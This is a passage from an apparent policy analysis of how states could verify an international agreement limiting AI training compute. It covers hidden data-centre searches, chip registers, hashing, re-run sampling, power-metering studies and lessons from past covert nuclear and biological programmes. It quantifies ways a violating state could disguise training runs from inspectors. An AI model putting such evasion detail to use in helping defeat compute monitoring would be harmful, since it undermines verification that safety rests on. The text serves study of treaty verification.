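| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | Airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
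| Electricity records | Help from utilities | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Records and human sources | Varies | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works |

Satellite images, aerial images and electricity records are only partly effective at finding a deliberately hidden data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they fail at 10,000 and below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding a site of 100,000 would be difficult, but that searchers still could not fully rule one out. They stress that the effect of active concealment is very uncertain, and that public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, which suggests it considers their current methods inadequate.

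Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work, suggests that a pause is probably enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure assumes that no one is actively hiding the site. Anyone breaking an agreement has a strong reason to hide, so the ratings for hidden sites are more relevant. They suggest a limit closer to 100,000.

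Either limit is far too high for building searches to enforce the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. At half speed, 10,000 H100s could complete the largest training run it permits in a little over two days, and 100 could do it in about eight months. Searches could still prevent a secret project on the scale of today's largest data centres, which is closer to what Plan A needs. The plan's median estimate for a Chinese diversion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 2 gigawatts if the chips were H100s and about 300 megawatts if they were four years newer. Hiding that many chips would require at least one very conspicuous site or many smaller ones. Even so, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

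### Why chips are a better target than buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose that states monitor the construction of data centres but rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them. Such a site draws about 6 megawatts, and hundreds of existing data centres have more power than that. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites, so a project that needed 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites of 5,000 each. A determined state could afford this even if it raised the project's costs by 30 per cent.

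Another reason to track chips is that the agreement would regulate them. More than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI, so a search of all large data centres would mostly turn up irrelevant ones. Some would run classified government networks, and inspectors would have to ask for access just to learn that they contained no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 essential chip factories, and this concentration of production also favours tracking chips.

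The search for buildings may be underrated. Splitting a project makes each site harder to find, but discovering any one of them would expose the violation. If a project had 20 sites, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery per year, the chance of finding at least one in a year would be 64 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be 18 per cent. So splitting protects a project only if each site is very well hidden, which the extra staff and deliveries make harder.

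Still, it seems right to prefer tracking chips wherever a register can cover them. Searchers have to find the chips that were already missing when the register began, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on the search, because progress may be easier on other parts of the problem.

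### Combining several weak methods

No single detection method has to be very good if a violator must evade several. Wasil and colleagues compare the methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another.

Suppose, for illustration, that in any year satellite images have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, supplier records 40 per cent, and human sources 50 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it that year is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, so together they have a 79 per cent chance of finding it.

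If searchers find nothing for a year, that is then evidence that no hidden site exists. Suppose a government starts by putting the chance that its rival has one at 10 per cent. The chance that a site exists and escapes notice for the year is 0.10 × 0.21, or 2.1 per cent, and the chance that there is no site is 90 per cent. If the year's search finds nothing, the government's estimate should fall to 2.1 out of 92.1, or about 2.3 per cent. After a second year with no find, it should be about 0.5 per cent.

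These results depend heavily on independence. Suppose instead that half of all covert projects were hidden well enough to defeat all three methods, and that the methods had detection chances of 60, 80 and 100 per cent against the other half. Each method would have the same average success rate as before. But together they would find only 50 per cent of sites, and a clean year would reduce the suspicion from 10 to about 5.3 per cent. A second clean year would not reduce it further, because the only sites left would be those that these methods never find.

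The truth probably lies between the two cases. Satellite images and electricity records measure different things, so a building that looks ordinary may still have a suspicious power supply. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. All three become weaker if the project employs only a few very loyal people. Small size weakens even more of the methods, because a small site gives off less heat, uses less power, buys less equipment and employs fewer people. A government that multiplies the methods' failure rates will therefore be too confident, especially about small sites and after several years of finding nothing.

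### False alarms and inspections

The calculation so far also assumes that the methods never produce false alarms. Suppose they have the same 79 per cent chance of flagging a state with a hidden site, but also a 20 per cent chance of flagging a state without one. An alarm would then raise a prior suspicion of 10 per cent to only about 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of alarms would be false.

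Small sites are also harder to find because there are more innocent buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, inspectors would have 3 to 13 false leads a year above 10 megawatts, and 100 to 300 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures leave out ordinary businesses that use a similar amount of power, of which the United States alone has millions.

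Searchers could resolve many alarms with a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that the state has not declared. Once inside, inspectors would easily recognise a large data centre by its server racks and cooling equipment, but they need an address first. A small cluster is much less obvious even from inside, because AI chips look much like other computer hardware. Finding a building empty rules out that site but provides little evidence about the rest of the country.

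A suspected site may be a military base or an intelligence agency's computing centre, and its owner may see a request to inspect it as an attempt at spying. A state that has opened several such places over false alarms will be less willing to open the next one. If inspectors therefore wait for stronger evidence, they will miss more real violations. A state that refuses a visit could be hiding a secret AI project or something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could presume the worst from it, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would discourage states from blocking inspections, but a state with other secrets would have to accept either the visit or the accusation.

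## Checking what declared data centres are doing

With a chip register and a search for hidden sites, a regime could locate almost all AI chips and still not know what they are being used for. The same chips can run an approved model one week and train a forbidden one the next, and the building looks the same from outside.

Misusing declared chips could matter as much as hiding chips. If China still had about an eighth of the world's compute in 2029, secretly using 6 per cent of its declared capacity would give it as much compute as all the hidden chips in Plan A's median estimate, without smuggling chips or disguising buildings.

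### What inspectors have to establish

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors of a declared data centre must confirm three conditions: that the operator did the work it reported, that this work followed the rules, and that the site did no other large job. An operator might break the first condition by claiming that a cluster spent March answering customers' questions when it was training a model. It might break the second by honestly reporting a training run and hoping inspectors miss that it lacked approval, and the third by leaving a large job out of an otherwise accurate report. All three checks need to be strong, because a violator would choose whichever violation inspectors were least likely to catch.

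Baker and colleagues define a large job as one that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. This definition keeps inspectors away from ordinary computing, but it is a coarse standard for some agreements. Two thousand H100s at half speed would do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, five times the ceiling on training runs in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A scheme that only caught large jobs could miss serious violations of that ceiling.

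The checks also have to protect secrets. Rivals would like to see a company's model weights, training methods and customer conversations, and some sites will do military work. Most proposals use hashes for this. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data. An operator can therefore give inspectors a hash of each record and keep the record itself. If inspectors later ask for the record, they can recalculate the hash and see whether the operator has altered it.

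### Switching chips off, and building checks into them

Chips cannot train anything without power, so inspectors could seal surplus chips in a storeroom and put cameras on the door. This would require no new technology, and inspectors would not need to learn what the chips had been used for. Because the owner loses the use of the chips, this suits MIRI's halt better than Plan A, under which most chips would stay in use.

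Another option is a chip that runs only while it holds a valid licence, a design described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). If licences expired regularly, chips in undeclared sites would stop working too. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. Alternatively, each state could license its own chips from a few known machines watched by foreign inspectors, who would see every licence but could not refuse one.

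Other built-in features could report what a chip has done. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of every job. Confidential computing lets a chip process encrypted data with a program that both sides have read, and release only the agreed result. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could limit how many chips work together and so block the largest training runs.

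Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Harack therefore thinks this kind of checking could start quickly. But Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. A state that owns the data centre can also take as long as it needs to attack the chips physically.

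Better features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. Harack points out that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by destroying it. Built-in features look useful as one check among several, but they are a poor basis for the whole scheme.

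### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could instead leave the AI chips as they are and monitor the data cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that handles all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. A simple optical splitter copies this signal to the operator, who can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else. The gateway also cleans up the timing and technical labels of each message, because someone might hide information in them. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for that data.

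Each side can check the output of the other's processors with its own, so it doesn't have to trust them. But both sides have to trust the guards and inspections that keep anyone from running a cable around the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A full installation would cost more, because the operator would have to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement required.

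The gateway is designed to catch the results of secret work as they leave the site, and would not directly prevent the work. The owner could still train a forbidden model, run it inside the building and smuggle out short answers, which are much easier to smuggle than a set of weights. Recorders on the links between chips would reveal more about the training. But Baker and colleagues say complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the AI chips, and perhaps to make millions of recorders.

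*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a system that engineers could build from existing parts and add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are design targets, and nobody has built the system yet.

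### Re-running random samples of the work

A matching hash proves that the operator has not changed a record since it submitted the hash. To find out whether the original record was true, inspectors can repeat some of the work. The operator divides its work into segments, such as the stretch of a training run between two saved copies of the model, and submits hashes of the code, data and result for each one. Inspectors then choose segments at random. The operator brings the original files to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, run the segment again, compare the results and release only the verdict.

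Harack proposes that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for such checks. Baker and colleagues describe a way to divide control of a facility like this. The inspectors would supply and run the computers so they could trust the results. The operator would control the doors, cables and outer walls so it could be confident its secrets stayed inside. The parties would have to build the facility first, but it could be small because it would repeat only a fraction of the work.

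If inspectors check 1 per cent of segments, each false segment has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked. The chance that 300 false segments all go unchecked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

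If each segment covers an hour, a 23-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a thousand H100s would consist of about 550 segments. Inspectors would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching an operator who disguised them all as something else.

Inspectors could detect misreporting at a large data centre by checking far less than 1 per cent of its records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. This holds whether the operator has ten million records or ten trillion.

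The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false segment. If a check worked only half the time, the chance of catching a violation spread over 300 segments would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate results that pass a re-run, and that researchers still need to develop tests for this.

Rerunning honest work also has to give the same result. AI chips often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly. Inspectors can either accept small differences, which leaves some room for deception, or require operators to fix the order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that a fixed order slows its work by about 5 per cent. Sceptics doubt that operators could keep the order fixed across every kind of training and inference as their software changes.

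A more basic limit is that re-running tests only the work the operator has reported. If the operator leaves a job out of its records, inspectors have nothing to re-run, so they need a separate measure of how much computing the chips have done.

### Metering power

Electricity use is one such measure. Inspectors can clamp their own meter onto a supply cable without touching the AI chips or trusting any of the operator's hardware. The meter is cheap compared with the other methods and reveals little about the operator's models.

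*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a power meter could detect training at a site that claimed to be doing inference. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The rhythm of training drifts, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches for tracking faint signals that drift.

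Researchers simulated a data centre in which one job, either inference or training, used 90 per cent of the power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. They tested a method for detecting when the main job was training from five-minute recordings of power use. With false alarms set at 1 per cent of the recordings in which the main job was inference, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm in power use detected 98 per cent of the steadiest runs, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and it misses about two-thirds of the runs if each reading is averaged over a full second.

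The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one hid a large share of the recordings, up to 73 per cent in its strongest form. Inspectors can watch for longer than five minutes, though, and over a day the method caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this evasion, with false alarms in about 0.1 per cent of innocent cases. The evasion also meant that a small language model needed 93 per cent more training compute to reach the same performance. At that rate, a violator with 10,000 chips would achieve little more than an honest developer with 5,000.

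Watching for several days would help less than one might expect, because about 25 of the 200 disguised runs would probably never have triggered this test. Runs with certain characteristics were also more likely to escape. A violator who understood the method might be able to design a run with those characteristics, so the figure of one in seven could be too optimistic.

The evidence comes from simulated power traces, and the estimate of how much evasion would hamper training comes from a model with only 30 million weights. A real site might have equipment that smooths its power draw, perhaps for ordinary engineering reasons, and inspectors would then need a meter closer to the chips. The method also detects a rhythm that some legitimate work shares, so bulk document processing or any training the agreement allows could set it off. It therefore suits sites allowed to run only inference better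 than it suits Plan A's companies, which keep training models under a ceiling.

A second study examined how much hidden computation of any kind a power meter could rule out. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should limit how much computation could have taken place, but the energy per operation depends on details that a meter cannot detect. If the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, inspectors have to accept a reading of 100, even though up to 20 of those units might have powered hidden computation.

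*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, a meter could miss work equal to 116% of what the machines could do at full capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) This worst case may be impossible to achieve in practice, but a schedule designed to defeat the meter still hid at least 41%. Total energy on its own is therefore a very weak limit on hidden work.

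The figure fell to 0.059, or 5.9 per cent of capacity, when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. That might be tolerable for Plan A, though on the assumptions at the start of this section it could double the compute available to a covert Chinese project. It is much too high for MIRI's halt, because 5.9 per cent of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

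### Open questions about Plan A's design

Plan A combines several methods to stop inference sites from training models. It would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips, limit the speed of the remaining connections, wipe the racks' memory from time to time and re-run samples of the recorded traffic. Technical readers raised questions about this design in 2026, and one of Plan A's authors agreed that several are still open.

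It is unclear how much the speed limit would slow training. At 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for a rack that handles text, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours. Conventional training needs an update every few seconds. But researchers have trained a smaller model with updates compressed more than a hundredfold and sent much less often. With methods like these, the limit might slow training only about tenfold, whereas the aim is closer to a thousandfold. Models that produce video also need much faster connections for legitimate work, and a higher limit for them would weaken the check.

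Wiping memory would limit how much a rack could learn between wipes. But in an early test, a complete wipe took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of a rack's storage untouched. The author suggested keeping storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to less than an hour.

Re-running the traffic would confirm that a certain program produced it, but inspectors would still have to decide whether that program was training a model. Plan A would address this by permitting only approved code and weights. The operator would worry about leaks if foreign inspectors owned the computers used for the re-run. Over an outgoing connection limited to 1,000 bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a ten-page description of a new training method would take about four minutes. Leaked research would matter less if the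 parties had already agreed to share most of their research, as Plan A recommends.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for trust by letting an operator prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. In one small experiment, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the computation. Sampling might still make the method practical, since proving one output in a billion would use about 0.1 per cent of a site's compute. Long conversations would increase the compute needed, and mistakes in proof software have let people prove false statements before.

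### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network recorders, and physical sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people.

Leading AI projects have employed many potential witnesses. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Future projects could have fewer contributors as AI takes over more of the engineering.

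The technical layers are not fully independent, because network recorders and power meters both rely on secure computers to analyse the evidence. A state that corrupted a facility serving both could defeat two layers at once.

Harack concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could within a few years of serious effort. This estimate assumes difficult conditions: developers can split training among small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules apply even to secret government work. Harack proposes obtaining trustworthy records either from chips with confidential computing or from new devices in the network. The parties would then test these records in the neutral data centre. A focused effort might produce the network devices in several months, while new chip features would take years.

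This is an informed judgement about designs, and it could be too optimistic once skilled attackers try to break them. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Much of that progress is still to come, since the studies from 2026 consist of designs, simulations and measurements on individual chips. If governments reached a deal suddenly, they would at first have to rely on sealed chips, inspections and human sources, and might have to keep more chips switched off than they would like.

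### A cheat who has to stay hidden

Cankaya argues that protecting this equipment from a state with some of the world's best hackers is easier than it looks, using the "covert adversary" model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that cheats on an agreement wants to remain a trusted member, so being caught once can ruin its plan, whereas a thief who openly attacks a company over the internet can keep trying after a thousand failures. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks, because only one of them has to catch the cheating.

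In this model, a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units to a state and the penalty is 20. A detection chance above 50 per cent would then deter it. If inspectors have an independent 1 per cent chance of catching the violation each day, their cumulative chance passes 50 per cent after 69 days and reaches 95 per cent after 300. Deterrence is less reliable if a state expects superintelligence to put it beyond punishment, because no realistic penalty would outweigh the gain.

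Cankaya also gives the main objection, that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret, and then use only attacks that had worked reliably. The daily chances of detection would no longer be independent, since an attack that worked on the first day would probably work on the three-hundredth. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at the same time, on every attempt. This is a good reply if the layers really differ and inspectors vary their checks unpredictably, but it is much weaker if the layers share a facility or a supplier.

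A violator might also escape blame when a hash does not match, by claiming that a software bug or a stray cosmic ray caused the mismatch. Such accidents could be frequent. If one honest check in 10,000 failed by accident, 3,200 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days, and an agreement would soon collapse if its members treated every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

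## What past secret weapons programmes show

Nobody has yet had to enforce an agreement on AI, so estimates of how well searchers would find secret projects rest on calculations, simulations and evidence from a few years of chip smuggling. But governments have hidden large weapons programmes from one another since the 1940s, and enough of these have come to light to show how long they stayed secret and what exposed them.

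The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion. Germany and Japan never learned how large it was. The Soviet Union, then an American ally but already a rival, learned much more. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. By 1945 at least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were passing secrets to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design, and historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Americans identified Fuchs only in 1949, after decoding old Soviet messages.

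### Iraq before 1991

Most later cases involve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that join promise never to make them, and accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards track nuclear material because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is harder to obtain than the rest of the weapon. Each state declares its material, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. But until the 1990s, the IAEA checked only what states had declared.

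Iraq had been a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. In 1981 Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq in 1991, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade. Some of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, which the IAEA inspected twice a year, but the declared facilities there covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere but had never done so, and no government had given it a reason to in Iraq.

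Foreign intelligence agencies missed the main part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme because they expected a different technology. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the two main types of uranium atom. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient. But Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, and export controls did not cover the parts. The main building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had transformers for 132 megawatts, about as much power as 100,000 H100 AI chips need. During the Gulf War of 1991, analysts thought the site might produce centrifuges or missiles. An American plane diverted from another mission happened to hit the building with a few rockets, and the Americans realised the building was important when they saw hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

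At full capacity, Tarmiya could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only 8 of its planned 70 machines were running when the war began. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They still found little on their first visit, because the Iraqis had stripped the buildings and scattered rubble over the traces. Then a defector described the calutron project, and reconnaissance photographs showed people digging up large discs that turned out to be the calutrons' magnets. Inspectors followed the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. They arrived at the next camp without notice. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred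 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove after the convoy and photographed the magnets. Iraq then admitted to its enrichment work and, Thorne reports, to nearly 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium.

Even this was incomplete, because Iraq went on hiding parts of its centrifuge and bomb-design work until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, left the country. The inspectors warned that finding "no indication" of banned work did not prove there was none, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of their reports.

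By 2003 American intelligence had made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq was hiding weapons it no longer had. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes an agency that was short of its own human sources and relied partly on a German-run informant of doubtful reliability. Iraq's record of deception presumably made the false alarm easier to believe, and other states that have hidden one programme may also find it very hard to convince anyone that they have no other.

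### Iran and Syria

Iran hid its small-scale centrifuge research for much longer than its large enrichment plant at Natanz, which came to light long before it was finished. In 2003 Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years (PBS, 2003). American intelligence was watching the construction at Natanz in 2001, and an Iranian exile group revealed the plant publicly in August 2002. By February 2003, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran had installed just over 100 centrifuges there, in a pilot plant. The planned commercial plant could have made enough material for 25 bombs a year.

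Iran then built a smaller plant, for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain at Fordow. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about the plant, apparently because it had realised that the American, British and French leaders knew. They announced the discovery publicly a few days later. Iran had been building the plant for about three years, and it was not yet running. Sanctions followed, and then a 2015 deal that restricted Iran's enrichment but has since collapsed.

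Inspectors can also lose track of material they once knew about. Iran has let the IAEA into only one facility, the Bushehr power station, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

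Syria hid a reactor in its eastern desert inside an ordinary-looking building without a cooling tower. It had begun buying material for the project by 2002. Israel discovered the reactor and bombed it in September 2007, and Syria cleared away the remains before inspectors arrived. The IAEA complained that Israel and the United States had not shared their suspicions in time for it to inspect the building. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its board then referred the case to the Security Council. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that Syria was by then sliding into civil war and little diplomacy followed.

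### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. From 1973, Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products, did much of the work. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

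In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They protested in private, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme and ordered it to stop, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

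Despite its size, the programme stayed largely hidden for about 17 years because it used little that outsiders could count. Microbes multiply, so a weapons laboratory does not need a large supply of a rare material. Its equipment also looks like that of a vaccine factory.

### The test-ban talks

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. States could use their own instruments to detect explosions in the air or under water, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so doubtful cases would require a site visit. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept and how much spying the visits would allow, rather than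 on seismology. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

The possibility that a state might hide a test was enough to bring about this result. Opponents of a full ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but supporters of the ban argued that it would be hard to exploit in practice and that the tester would risk getting caught. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* separates the question of how well instruments can monitor tests from the question of whether that is good enough for security. Better instruments have largely resolved the first question. A network of about 300 stations has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Yet the full ban that states negotiated in 1996 is still not in force.

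The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, so testing moved underground and continued for decades. An AI agreement limited to what outsiders can easily see, such as very large data centres, would likewise be easier to sign, but it would push risky work into whatever it left out.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Programme | Years hidden (approximate) | Exposed by | What followed |
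|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 9 | War, a defector and inspections | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Iranian centrifuges, up to Natanz | 17 | Foreign intelligence and an exile group | Inspections and sanctions |
| Fordow | 3 | Foreign intelligence | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Syrian reactor | 5 | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed it |
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 | A defector | Private protests, then a partial admission |

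These programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 51 years and were exposed five times, a rate of roughly 10 per cent a year. At that rate, rivals would find 27 per cent of secret programmes within three years and 65 per cent within ten. The chance of finding one in any given month would be less than 1 per cent. This record would therefore be more reassuring under Plan A than under MIRI's halt, which a violator could breach within weeks.

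This figure is very rough because it rests on five cases, some with uncertain starting dates. It also averages over projects of very different sizes, and the contrast between Iran's research and its plant at Natanz suggests that size matters a lot. A modern regime should do better, because in four of the cases inspectors could in practice visit only declared sites, and in the Soviet case there were no inspectors. However, routine inspections did not expose any of the five.

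### What made detection work

Inspectors have been most successful at guarding known stocks of a scarce material. Baker finds that in about 50 years no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. Measurements at declared sites can also reveal earlier cheating. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it claimed.

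Inspectors need the right to look for undeclared sites. The negotiators who designed the original safeguards thought that such a right was politically impossible. They also assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret plants, and that most countries could not build one. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. Those that do must report related activities such as centrifuge manufacturing. They must also let inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of nuclear material. Inspectors found unexplained uranium this way at three undeclared sites in Iran.

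Nobody has discovered a secret reactor or enrichment plant that a state built or ran while it was applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons under the protocol, so the protocol has hardly been tested. The checks can also take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared activities. The IAEA also depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

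Those agencies have often depended on a single well-placed person. American intelligence knew by the late 1950s that Israel was working on a bomb, and by the 1980s it estimated that Israel had 20 to 30 weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at the Israeli reactor, gave a newspaper photographs that suggested Israel had 100 to 200. Satellites alone are less reliable. They showed India preparing a nuclear test in 1995, and American pressure helped to stop it. In 1998 India hid its preparations at the same site better, and the CIA had no source who knew about them. Hansen reports that American intelligence gave no warning of the tests that May, although the new Indian government had indicated that it intended to test.

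Evidence is also more useful when there is a clear line between permitted and forbidden work. The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 banned the whole class of intermediate-range missiles, so any that inspectors found was a violation. An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations, so Iran could argue that Natanz had a civilian purpose. That argument was much weaker for Fordow, which was too small to supply a power station but large enough to supply a bomb programme. Negotiators can create some of these distinctions. The Americans and Soviets required different types of missile to look different, and Plan A would similarly strip inference sites of their fast networks.

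### How far AI chips resemble uranium

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking very large training runs would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have already managed. Much of the comparison holds. Advanced chips are scarce and come from a few factories. They are among the hardest parts of a frontier project to obtain, just as enriched uranium is among the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain. The number of large sites is also similar. The IAEA inspects over 1,400 facilities a year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and the highest estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts is slightly lower. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they become outdated within years, whereas uranium that a state hid in 1991 would still work in a bomb.

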